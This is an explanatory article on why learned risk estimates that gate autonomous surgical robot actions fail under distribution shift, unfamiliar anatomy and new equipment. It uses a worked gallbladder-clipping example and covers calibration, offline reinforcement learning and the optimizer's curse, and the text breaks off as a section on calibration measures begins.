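# Learned risk estimates in surgery under distribution shift, and out-of-distribution checks on proposed tasks

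## Task proposals, risk estimates and the terms needed to judge them

In hospitals today, surgeons control the robots used in surgery. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes robotically assisted devices as a means for the surgeon to control and move instruments through one or more tiny incisions. In some research prototypes and patents, software proposes the next step of the operation and estimates from past procedures how likely that step is to cause harm. The system uses this estimate as a safety check. If the estimate is low, the system either carries out the step or asks the surgeon to approve it. Unfamiliar anatomy or a new camera can make the estimate badly wrong, and its apparent precision does not reveal the error.

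### One proposal, from camera to clip

Gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy) is a convenient example. The gallbladder sits under the liver and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon closes the cystic duct with clips and cuts it, but must leave the common bile duct intact. Inflammation and scarring can make one duct look like the other, and a clip across the common bile duct blocks the flow of bile from the liver.

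Suppose a robot assisting in a gallbladder removal proposes to clip the cystic duct. A model estimates the risk of bile duct injury at 0.68%, and the system allows any task with an estimated risk below 1%. The example and its numbers are invented.

A camera inside the abdomen supplies video, the robot's joints supply the positions of the instruments, and the hospital record may add the patient's age, diagnosis and earlier operations. Software labels the structures in the video, such as the cystic duct and the artery beside it. A planning component uses the labelled scene to produce a *task proposal*, a specific next action that the software suggests or plans to carry out. In this case, the proposal is to place a clip on the cystic duct at a marked point. A second model takes the scene and the proposal and returns a *risk estimate*, the predicted probability of a stated harm. Here the estimate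 is P(bile duct injury | this scene, this clip) = 0.68%.

The next step is the *gate*, the rule that lets a proposal go ahead, withholds it or passes it to the surgeon. In the example, the gate compares 0.68 with 1, and the proposal passes. Depending on the design, the robot may then wait for the surgeon's approval, or start moving while the surgeon watches and can stop it. If the robot closes the clip on the wrong duct, the surgeon may not be able to undo the damage.

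*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) summarises IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical devices with some autonomy, as separating four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The gate in this chain comes between selection and execution. Two systems with identical arms and risk models can still differ in who selects the option, which matters a good deal when the risk model is wrong.

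Mistakes early in the chain carry through to the end. If the labelling software mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the risk model may well return the low risk of clipping a cystic duct, and the gate will then pass a clip that is certain to do harm. Comparing 0.68 with 1 cannot reveal this error.

How a risk estimate is used also matters. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scheme that the FDA's device centre put forward for discussion in August 2026. The scheme grades a device on two axes: where it falls between giving information and acting alone, and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on an incorrect output. A function that only displays a risk score sits lower on the first axis than one that directs an action. The scheme covers generative AI and is not binding, but the distinction fits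 the gallbladder robot well, because a surgeon can weigh a 0.68% estimate shown on a screen against other information, whereas a gate uses the same figure to release a clip.

### Three different things called "risk"

"Risk" can refer to at least three quantities in a surgical risk model, so when a company says it has validated one, it needs to specify which quantity the model estimates.

The oldest kind of risk estimate is the patient's risk of complications or death from the operation as a whole, which doctors usually estimate beforehand. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) reviews the established tools, all of which predict this risk. The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) uses six preoperative variables to predict death within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery. The American College of Surgeons' calculator, called NSQIP after the quality programme behind it,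 draws on data from 1.4 million patients at 393 hospitals. It uses 21 preoperative predictors to estimate the risks of several complications, including pneumonia and kidney failure. The NELA calculator predicts death after emergency laparotomy, an urgent opening of the abdomen. POSSUM, from 1991, combines 12 physiological variables with six about the operation. Some newer deep-learning models also use readings taken during surgery, but they still predict postoperative complications. None of these tools takes as input which structure is about to be clipped.

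A gate needs the probability that a particular action causes a particular injury. Software that interprets the video comes closer to this than any preoperative score. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes machines that might recognise anatomy in the picture or warn that an instrument is nearing vulnerable tissue. But neither an anatomical label nor a distance to tissue is a probability of injury. To estimate that probability from them, developers have to link many scenes and actions to what later happened to the patients, and serious injuries are rare. At a rate of 0.5%, 2,000 recorded operations contain about ten injuries, which is very little data for learning what a dangerous clip looks like, let alone for distinguishing a risk of 0.68% from one of 1.5%.

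Roboticists often mean a third quantity, the chance that the robot fails at its task, such as by dropping the clip or closing it on nothing. A model trained on a robot's log of completed and failed attempts predicts this chance. Laboratory success rates measure it after the fact. For example, Nordqvist reports a 100% success rate for SRT-H, a Johns Hopkins robot that operated on eight gallbladders outside the body.

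A patient's risk of dying after surgery, the chance that a task fails and the chance that it causes harm can differ widely. A frail patient with heart failure may face a high risk of death but have a cystic duct that is easy to clip, while a healthy thirty-year-old may have confusing anatomy. A dropped clip is a task failure but may hurt nobody. The worst combination is a clip that closes firmly and exactly where the software aimed it, but across the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct. A log of task outcomes could record that as a success. A low preoperative score or a high success rate is therefore no evidence that a proposed clip is safe, and a gate that relies on either does not check the clip's safety.

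### Levels of autonomy, and what hospitals use in late 2026

Researchers grade surgical robots on scales adapted from those for self-driving cars. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, follows a six-level version. At Level 0, the surgeon controls every motion. A Level 1 robot assists, for instance by constraining the surgeon's hand to a safe path. A Level 2 robot carries out a single task on its own but cannot change the plan. A Level 3 robot adjusts a plan as it goes and decides which task to do next, which makes this level the closest match for the gallbladder robot. A Level 4 robot devises the plan and carries it out, and a Level 5 robot is fully autonomous.

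The same review distinguishes automatic machines, which make small corrections to their settings and fail when conditions vary too much, from autonomous ones, which can make large adaptations by replanning. This ability makes autonomy attractive, but it also means an autonomous robot can continue into situations for which it has hardly any data, where an automatic one would have stopped working.

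A surgical robot's autonomy level means little unless the scale is named, because different scales give similar robots different levels. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci, the best-known surgeon-operated robot, at Level 0. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, start their scale at Level 1, where they put robots under continuous surgeon control. They place a machine that mills bone for joint replacement at Level 3, whereas Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, count robotic bone milling as Level 4.

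The firmest starting point for the United States is the count by Lee and colleagues, who screened nearly 38,000 FDA database records and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. Forty-two were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3, and none higher. The Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) cites the same 6% share but gives suturing and tissue manipulation as the examples, which makes soft-tissue autonomy sound much closer to the clinic than it is. On all the Level 2 and 3 robots, the surgeon reviews the automated actions and chooses which ones the robot executes. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA filings. These features helped line up the patient's anatomy, move the camera and take measurements. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical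 test data.

That count stops in December 2023, but later sources broadly agree with it. Gumbs and colleagues, writing in August 2026, say that most robotic surgery is still remote manipulation by a surgeon. They also point out that machines already alter tissue autonomously in routine practice. Lasers reshape the cornea, robots mill bone, and radiosurgery systems deliver a planned dose to a target in the brain. In each case a clinician sets or approves the plan and the machine runs a programmed sequence under supervision. Because this autonomy is programmed rather than learned, the machines' track record doesn't show how well a model would choose the next step based on past cases.

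Surgeons still control the robots used in soft-tissue surgery. Medtronic (2026) announced on 17 November that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot, which a surgeon operates from a console, for gallbladder removal and other abdominal operations. The Robot Report lists a first operation in which AI autonomously guided the camera of Levita's MARS platform, but the AI did not move tissue. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that calls autonomous soft-tissue surgery early-stage, with all the advanced demonstrations done on tissue outside the body or in preclinical animal work. The robot that proposes its own clip is also at this laboratory stage.

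Regulators are still working out what to require of surgical robots. In September 2026, the FDA released a 50-page draft guidance on robotically assisted devices. It covers latency, instrument control, software and clinical data, among other topics, according to Kelly (2026) in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. The agency scheduled a separate two-day workshop in December on machines with autonomous or remote-control capabilities. In its notice of the workshop, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the FDA invites manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience so that it can better evaluate benefits and risks.

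### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Two properties of a risk model are easy to confuse, and a gate depends heavily on the one that gets less attention.

*Discrimination* is how well the model ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. For the gallbladder robot, a model with good discrimination gives a clip in dense scar tissue a higher risk than a clip on a clean, isolated duct. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who suffered the harm a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 68 of every 10,000 clips with an estimated risk of 0.68% injure a bile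 duct.

A model can have the first property without the second. Here are two sets of predictions for the same four groups of 1,000 invented patients.

| Group | Bile duct injuries | Observed rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear anatomy | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Mild inflammation | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| Severe inflammation | 12 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Dense scarring | 30 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.75% |

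Both models rank the four groups correctly by risk. AUROC depends only on order, so both score 0.735, and no other ordering of these groups would score higher. The score is below 1 because most patients come to no harm even in the worst group. But Model B underestimates the risk in every group by a factor of four, predicting about 12 injuries in total when 49 occurred.

With Model A, the 1% gate stops the two most dangerous groups, which account for 42 of the 49 injuries, but with Model B it stops nobody. If the model in the running example underestimated risk by the same factor as Model B, its 0.68% estimate would correspond to a true risk of about 2.7%, and a published AUROC would not reveal the error.

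Calibration alone is also not enough. A model that gave all 4,000 patients the average rate, 1.225%, would be calibrated by the definition above, but the gate would stop every operation, including the easy ones. A gate needs a model that separates higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones and gives accurate risk estimates, especially near the threshold.

The mismatch occurs in real patients' records. Bedford and colleagues describe a comparison in which SORT, with an AUROC of 0.922, discriminated better than POSSUM and its later variant, but all three tools over-predicted risk. Over-prediction makes a gate stop too often. Model B's error is the dangerous one, but AUROC detects neither error. Statisticians measure these errors separately, using the calibration slope and intercept.

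### Unfamiliar cases and thin evidence

A model can be well calibrated at the hospital that supplied its data and lose that calibration elsewhere. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is now used on. The gallbladder model would face a shift if it were trained on planned operations and then used at a hospital that takes mostly emergencies, with far more inflamed tissue. A new make of camera that renders the bile ducts in a slightly different colour is also a shift. Shift can also come from the passage of time alone. Bedford and colleagues report that, as patients and practice changed, the mortality predicted by EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, rose to more than double what hospitals observed.

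Distribution shift is a property of a whole stream of cases, whereas an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is a single input unlike the training data in a way that may make the model's output unreliable. Examples include a frame in which blood covers the lens, and a patient whose cystic duct joins the right hepatic duct when every training case had it joining further down. A hospital can have a marked shift without any OOD inputs if it starts seeing more of the difficult but familiar cases, and it can meet an OOD input when nothing else has changed. A check for OOD inputs will therefore miss some shifts, and a monthly audit of injury rates comes too late to protect a patient with unusual anatomy.

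The last two terms describe why a prediction is uncertain. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance or noise, and collecting more similar data does not remove it. For example, two ducts may look identical on video and take identical clips, but one tears because of a weakness in its wall that the camera cannot detect. Ten thousand more videos would allow a precise estimate of how often this happens but would not show which duct will tear next, though a different kind of measurement might. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of relevant data, and more data could reduce it. If the training set holds three patients with the unusual duct junction, the model has almost no basis for estimating a probability for the fourth, and three hundred more such patients would help a great deal.

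A risk estimate of 0.68% expresses the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. It could summarise thousands of clips on ducts like this one, or be extrapolated from three. Some clinical models do report the difference. Bedford and colleagues describe RUNE, a model that predicts the risk of death after emergency laparotomy. It gives each patient a distribution of possible risks instead of a single figure, to reflect imprecision in the model and gaps in the patient's record. The gate in the gallbladder example only compares a single number with 1%, so it lets an estimate of 0.68% through whether the estimate is well supported or a guess.

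## Why risk estimates fail on unfamiliar anatomy and equipment

A claim that a risk model is calibrated always refers to a particular group of patients. Write x for everything the model receives about a scene and a proposed action, f(x) for its risk estimate, and y = 1 when the patient suffers the injury. In the training population, calibration means that for every estimate p,

P_train(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p.

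Many different scenes can get the same estimate, so the left side is an average over them:

P_train(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = Σ P_train(y = 1 | x) × P_train(x | f(x) = p),

where the sum runs over all scenes with the estimate p. The first factor is the true risk in a scene, and the second is how common that scene is among those with the same estimate. A new hospital can change either factor while the model goes on returning p.

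### Case mix, findings and base rates

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) sets out the standard names for these changes. A changed case mix is a *covariate shift*, in which p(x) changes but P(y = 1 | x) stays the same, so only the weights in the sum change. Suppose the model estimates a 1% risk both for mildly inflamed gallbladders, whose true risk is 0.5%, and for severely inflamed ones, whose true risk is 1.5%. With equal numbers of each in the training set, the average true risk is 1% and the model is calibrated. At a hospital that takes mostly emergencies, nine in ten of these scenes might be severe, which would raise the average true risk to 1.4%. A model that estimated every scene's risk correctly would stay calibrated, because scenes with the same estimate would all have the same true risk, whatever their weights. Real models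 make errors, and these tend to be largest on scenes that were rare in training.

POSSUM, one of the preoperative scores described earlier, has this kind of uneven error. According to Bedford and colleagues, its developers fitted it to 1,372 general surgery patients in Liverpool in 1988 and 1989, and critics later found that it overestimated deaths among low-risk patients. A hospital that treats mainly low-risk patients would see that error far more often than one with sicker patients. A revised version, P-POSSUM, used the same variables with different weights and was better calibrated.

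In a *concept shift*, P(y = 1 | x) itself changes, so the same findings carry a different risk. This probably accounts for part of the drift in EuroSCORE, the heart surgery score that came to overpredict deaths. As care improves, a patient of the same age and heart function becomes less likely to die, but a score fitted to older operations still predicts the earlier, higher risk.

A changed base rate is a *label shift*. The overall injury rate π changes, while injured patients still look like earlier injured patients and uninjured ones like earlier uninjured ones. Bayes' rule shows the effect:

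odds of injury given x = [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

Label shift changes the second bracket but not the first. This alters the true risk in every scene and, to a lesser extent, how common each scene is. If π rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, every patient's odds go up about threefold, and a correct estimate of 0.68% should become 2.03%. Developers can also cause label shift. Injuries are rare, so a team may add extra videos of operations that went wrong to its training set. If injuries make up one in ten training cases but one in 200 cases in practice, a scene that the model puts at 10% has a true risk of 0.5%. The team knows how it chose its videos, so it can correct this error with the formula above.

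### An anatomical variant missing from the data

The 0.68% in the running example is itself an average. Suppose that 5% of the training patients had a variant duct junction, where a clip at the proposed point injures the bile duct 6% of the time. The other 95% had the usual anatomy and a risk of 0.4%. The two look the same on the video, and the hospital record doesn't mention the difference. Then

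0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 0.4% = 0.30% + 0.38% = 0.68%.

The model is calibrated and can't do better with the inputs it has, but no patient has a risk of 0.68%. Even at the hospital that supplied the data, the 5% of patients with the variant suffer 44% of the injuries, and the gate passes all of these patients.

Now move the robot to a referral centre, where other hospitals send their difficult cases and 30% of patients have the variant:

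0.30 × 6% + 0.70 × 0.4% = 1.80% + 0.28% = 2.08%.

The video looks the same as before, so the model still estimates the risk at 0.68% and the gate opens. Over 1,000 clips, the model predicts about 7 injuries but about 21 occur, 18 of them in the 300 patients with the variant. This can also happen outside referral centres, because the true average risk passes the 1% threshold once about 11% of patients have the variant.

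What kind of shift is this? Write z for the anatomy:

P(y = 1 | x) = Σ P(y = 1 | x, z) × P(z | x).

The risks of 6% and 0.4% are the same at both hospitals, and only P(z | x), the share of variants among scenes that look alike, has changed. A statistician at the referral centre who had the videos and outcomes, but no record of duct anatomy, would find that identical-looking scenes now led to injury three times as often. The statistician would see this as concept shift, and Sinha and colleagues also use that term for changes in important unobserved features. If the centre recorded the anatomy, the same change would be an ordinary change in case mix, and a model that used the anatomy data would handle it correctly.

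No check of the video would reveal the problem in this example, because nothing in the video has changed. The centre could count injuries, but that takes time, and patients are harmed in the meantime. It could then raise every estimate to 2.08%, but the gate would stop all 1,000 operations, including the 700 with a risk of 0.4%. Only a measurement of the anatomy, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts with contrast dye before the surgeon places the clip, would separate the two groups.

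### New cameras, instruments, energy devices and software

Equipment needs separate treatment because changing it can affect several steps between the surgical scene and an injury. These changes also tend to happen on a known date, so a hospital can test the old estimates on the new equipment before relying on them.

A new camera changes the image but not the duct or its risk, and software trained on the old camera's images may label the new ones wrongly. Kitaguchi, Fujino and colleagues (2022), in *Limited generalizability of single deep neural network for surgical instrument segmentation*, measured this on recorded operations by changing one factor at a time. They trained a network to outline three instruments in 4,074 images from 85 bowel operations, all filmed with Olympus equipment, and then tested it on other recordings. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the network's outline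 and the human one, divided by the total area the two cover. Average precision reflects both how many instruments the network found and how many of its detections were correct.

| Test condition | Operations | Images | Average precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 10 | 369 | 0.941 | 0.887 |
| Two other makes of camera | 5 | 103 | 0.866 | 0.671 |
| Forceps with slightly different tips | 3 | 124 | 0.772 | 0.676 |
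| Other types of surgery | 16 | 223 | 0.588 | 0.395 |
| Gallbladder removals among these | 5 | 81 | 0.468 | 0.300 |

The gallbladder result is the most worrying for the running example because the network had trained on the same camera and instruments, and only the background was new. The test sets are small, and the network outlined metal tools, so these figures don't give the error rate for bile ducts. But Kitaguchi and colleagues used only images in which the instrument was clearly visible and left out any with mist or poor focus, which a live operation would include.

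A robot's instruments affect how it carries out an action. The risk model scores placing a clip at a marked point, but a worn cable might put the clip two millimetres away, and the score would then be for a different action from the one the robot performed. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose motors slowly degrade until a learned model of its motion becomes dangerously inaccurate. Gradual wear like this may not look unusual at any one moment.

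Energy devices cut and seal tissue with heat. If a new device spreads heat further than the old one, the same movement in the same scene burns a neighbouring duct more often. This is a concept shift, and a model whose inputs don't include the type of device can't adjust for it.

Software updates are easy to overlook because no one in the operating room handles anything new. Suppose an update makes the labelling network draw tighter outlines around ducts. The measured gap between the clip and the common bile duct grows by a millimetre, and the risk model, fitted to the old outlines, returns a lower risk estimate. The new network may well be more accurate than the old one and pass all its own tests.

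### Organs out of their usual surroundings

A change of background can stop a network from recognising a familiar tool. One explanation is that networks learn an object's surroundings along with the object. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot that identifies a pan partly from the kitchen around it and fails to recognise the pan when someone leaves it on a sofa.

*Handling Geometric Domain Shifts in Semantic Segmentation* (Seidlitz, Sellner and colleagues, 2024) tested how changes in an organ's surroundings affect segmentation. It extends experiments that the same group first reported in *Semantic segmentation of surgical hyperspectral images under geometric domain shifts* (2023). The group took 600 images of open surgery on 33 pigs with a hyperspectral camera, which records 100 spectral bands where an ordinary camera records three, and also reconstructed an ordinary colour version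 of each image. Annotators labelled 19 classes, including the liver, gallbladder and fat. In some images, linen covered every organ except one, and in others gloved hands hid part of the scene. To imitate the removal of an organ, the researchers erased its pixels from existing images, because real removals would have needed an impractical number of animals.

On normal scenes, networks that processed the whole image had Dice coefficients (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.83 with ordinary colour images and 0.86 with hyperspectral images. When the geometry changed, scores fell by 10 to 46% for colour and 5 to 45% for hyperspectral data, depending on the scenario, so hyperspectral data helped little in the worst cases. In the removal test on hyperspectral images, scores fell most for the gallbladder when the liver was missing. The liver makes up 83.9% of the gallbladder's border on average,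 so the network evidently relied on it.

Networks that classified each pixel by its spectrum alone did not get worse when the researchers isolated or removed organs. But they had the lowest overall accuracy, so discarding context is a poor solution. Seidlitz and colleagues instead cut organs out of some training images and pasted them, with their labels, into others. This "organ transplantation" improved scores under changed geometry by up to 67% for colour images and 90% for hyperspectral images, and it restored scores on the real test images to about the normal level.

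That is a strong result for such a simple method, but it comes from open surgery on pigs. Keyhole surgery has closer views, fewer visible neighbouring organs and more deformed tissue, and Seidlitz and colleagues leave it to future work. The method also requires someone to anticipate the change. Pasting a gallbladder onto the bowel teaches a network that gallbladders can appear in odd places, but doesn't prepare it for a duct that joins at the wrong point. *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations* instead updates the network during use. In a robot with a gate, such updates would also change the inputs to the risk model during the operation, so a developer would have to validate the network and the risk model together.

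### Clips that surgeons decided against

The failures described so far involve the kinds of clips that surgeons place. A robot that generates its own proposals can also suggest clips that a surgeon would have refused to place, and records of past operations contain no outcomes for those.

Suppose 1,000 patients have badly scarred gallbladders that look alike on video. In 300 of them, the surgeon moves the tissue about, becomes confident of having identified the duct, and clips it, with a 0.5% risk of injury. In the other 700, the surgeon isn't confident and finishes the operation without clipping it, perhaps by removing only part of the gallbladder. Clipping would have injured 8% of these patients. The archive therefore contains 300 cases of clipping in dense scar, with one or two injuries, and a model fitted to it would estimate the risk at 0.5%. If a robot proposed clipping in all 1,000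 patients and every proposal was carried out, 57 or 58 patients would be injured.

Testing the model on a held-out part of the archive doesn't expose this error, because the same surgeons' judgement determined which clips were placed in those cases, and their injury rate is also 0.5%. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain that nobody observes the outcome of a decision that differs from the recorded one, so a test set can show whether a model predicts well but not directly whether its choices are good. Inverse probability weighting is one sound way around this. It uses only the cases where the new rule and the old decision agree, and gives more weight to decisions that were unlikely at the time. It requires known probabilities for each past decision, ideally from a randomised trial. Surgeons don't clip ducts at random,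 and the method has no cases to weight in situations where they never clip.

A closely related failure occurs in *offline reinforcement learning*, in which software learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes *extrapolation error*, in which the software assigns unrealistic values to combinations of situation and action that the recordings don't contain. During training, such software estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. If that next action is missing from the data, its estimated value may be arbitrarily wrong, and picking the highest estimate tends to select overestimates. The errors then pass back into the values of earlier actions. A robot that could experiment would try the overrated action, get a worse result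 than predicted and correct the estimate, but software trained only on fixed recordings can't do this.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation with Hopper, a standard test in which software learns to make a one-legged figure hop. They trained new software on a million recorded steps in each of three settings, and each time it performed much worse than the software that had produced the recordings, even when both learned from identical data. The setting closest to an archive of competent surgery used only an expert's recordings. There, the new software soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. A model that scores a single clip should be more stable because it doesn't calculate its estimates from estimates of future values, but its scores for clips outside the archive are no better supported.

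### Confident estimates far from the data

Many neural networks give more confident estimates as their inputs become stranger, when less confident ones would be more useful. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from the ReLU, a common component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a straight-line function in each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region that extends forever, where the network's raw output keeps rising or falling along a straight line. The final step converts the raw output s into a probability, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) when there are two outcomes, so the probability moves towards 0 or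 1.

A risk of 0.68% corresponds to a raw output of about −5. If an unusual measurement lowers the output by another 3 along the same line, the risk estimate drops to 0.034%, and after 2 more it is below 0.005%. The estimate therefore becomes more reassuring as the case becomes less like anything in the training set. The slope could just as easily point the other way and cause a false alarm, but then the gate would at least stop the task.

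Hein and colleagues also show that dividing the raw output by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, can't solve the problem, because a straight line divided by a constant is still a straight line. Their proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to video, where pixel brightness has a maximum. However, the same paper found that networks could be highly confident about images of pure noise. A radial basis function network instead bases its output on distance from the training examples, and far from all of them it gives every outcome about the same probability. For a model that predicts injury or no injury, that is about a 50% risk of injury, which is high enough for any sensible check to block the task.

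### Choosing the lowest risk selects underestimates

A planner that compares several clips and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk tends to underestimate the risk of the clip it picks, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose there are 20 candidate clips, all with a true risk of 2%, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.87, so the lowest estimate averages 2 − 1.87 × 0.5 = 1.07%. Since the clips are equally risky, the planner is only picking the one whose risk the model underestimated most.

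With a gate at 1%, the number of candidates matters a great deal:

| Candidate clips, all with a true risk of 2% | Average lowest estimate | Chance that the lowest is under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.42% | 11% |
| 20 | 1.07% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.75% | 90% |

A team could therefore make its robot more dangerous by improving the planner to consider more options, without changing the risk model or the threshold.

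Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when all the estimates are unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for quantities to minimise, such as risk. It uses Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the lowest estimate is, on average, never above the lowest of the options' average estimates.

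Real candidates usually differ in true risk, and the optimizer's curse weakens when one of them is clearly safer, though more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the article's simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first printed. Shared errors also weaken the curse. The risk estimates for twenty clips in one scene depend on the same video and the same model, and if the correlation between their errors were 0.8, the lowest estimate in the example would average about 1.58%. However, a shared error can make all 20 estimates too low together.

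Bastani and colleagues argue that even an accurate model can overestimate the benefit of the decisions it is used to choose. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieved. The usual method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, still reported gains of around 60%. They also show with worked examples that large false gains can remain when the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on held-out data, and when separate samples are used for choosing and evaluating. Biases that are small on past decisions may be large on the decisions an optimiser prefers. In surgery, calibration on clips chosen by surgeons therefore doesn't ensure calibration on clips chosen by software.

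Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards what one would expect before seeing it. In the simplest version,

adjusted risk = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m),

where m is the average risk of such clips, τ is the spread of their true risks and σ is the spread of the model's errors. In the 20-clip example the true risks don't vary, so τ is zero and every adjusted risk is 2%, which is correct. If τ and σ were equal, an estimate of 1% would move halfway, to 1.5%. The adjustment is only as good as m, and an m from the wrong hospital brings back the shifts described earlier.

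### Penalising poorly supported proposals

The model's errors are also probably larger for some clips than for others. Suppose ten of the 20 clips resemble many past ones and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the other ten are unusual and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest estimate then comes from the unusual ten about 99 times in 100. If the planner simply picks the lowest estimate, it will therefore tend to choose the clips about which the archive has the least information.

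The standard remedy is to charge for thin evidence. The planner ranks each proposed action a in scene x by

estimated risk(x, a) + λ × u(x, a),

where u grows as relevant data become scarcer and λ sets how heavily that counts, and the gate compares this sum with its threshold. Take a familiar clip with an estimate of 0.7% and a penalty of 0.2 points, and an unusual one with an estimate of 0.5% and a penalty of 1.5. By estimate alone the planner picks the unusual clip. With the penalty the totals are 0.9% and 2.0%, so it picks the familiar one, which passes a 1% gate.

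Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, distinguish two kinds of loss to show what such a penalty can achieve. First, a poorly recorded action may look good by luck and mislead the learner. The penalty eliminates this loss if u is, with high probability, at least as large as the model's error. Second, the data may lack the best action, and no algorithm can make up for that. In surgery, the main difficulty is finding a u that reliably meets the condition for eliminating the first loss. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) computes u from the average distance between a recorded action and its nearest neighbours in the data. Disagreement among separately trained networks could also serve as u.

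Fujimoto and colleagues were stricter and limited the software to actions close to those in the recordings. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied related ideas to surgery in *SutureFormer*, which predicts a needle's path. At each step, the software chooses one of eight directions or stays still, and its training includes a term that lowers the value of directions the surgeon didn't take. They trained and tested it on 1,158 needle paths from video of kidney operations on 50 patients. On the seven patients held back for testing, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths was 58.6% smaller than with the best competing method. The software didn't move a needle, though, and the test measured how closely it matched the surgeon's path rather than whether it would avoid injury.

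Training a robot to keep to recorded actions can leave it unprepared for changes in equipment. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) points out that software trained this way does not learn how to recover from unrecorded actions. If a worn instrument turns a familiar command into an unfamiliar movement, the robot ends up in a situation its training did not cover, even though the command incurred almost no penalty.

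A penalty also doesn't help with the variant duct. Thousands of recorded clips look just like the proposed one, so u is close to zero and the proposal still passes at 0.68%.

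## Measuring calibration at new hospitals and on new equipment

Testing whether a risk model is calibrated at a new hospital requires running it on that hospital's cases and comparing its estimates with the patients' outcomes. Developers often skip this comparison. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that calibration is the performance measure most often missing from machine-learning studies in medicine, and that it is frequently missing even when a study claims to have tested its model on outside data.

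### Choosing the harm and the cases to hold out

Before seeing any results, the team has to write down what counts as harm and how long after the operation to look for it. For the clip in the running example, the harm might be any bile duct injury that a scan or a second operation confirms within 90 days. If one hospital follows patients for 90 days and another only until they go home, the second hospital will record fewer injuries from the same surgery, and the model will seem to overestimate risk there.

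The team then sets cases aside for testing. To measure how the model performs at an unfamiliar hospital, the team leaves out every patient from one hospital, trains on the others, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. A random split is easier, but it puts patients with the same surgeons and the same camera in both the training and the test data, so it measures performance only under familiar conditions. The team also needs to leave out each make of camera, type of instrument, software version and anatomical group in turn. For example, leaving out every patient with the variant duct junction shows how the model performs on that anatomy without having trained on it. All frames from one video also have to stay on the same side of the split, because 18 frames of one duct still come from only one patient.

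The effects of hospitals and equipment are often hard to separate. If only one hospital has the new camera and the estimates there are wrong, either the camera or the patients could be the reason. Software updates are easier to isolate, because a team can run the old and new versions on the same stored videos. If the average estimate drops from 0.68% to 0.34%, the update has halved the estimates without any change in the risk, because the patients and their injuries are the same. The team can find this out without waiting for a new injury. To isolate the effect of a camera, the surgeon could film the same scene with each camera in turn.

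### Four measures, and what each hides when harm is rare

Write f for a case's risk estimate and y for its outcome, 1 for harm and 0 for none. The simplest measure is *calibration-in-the-large*:

calibration-in-the-large = mean(y) − mean(f).

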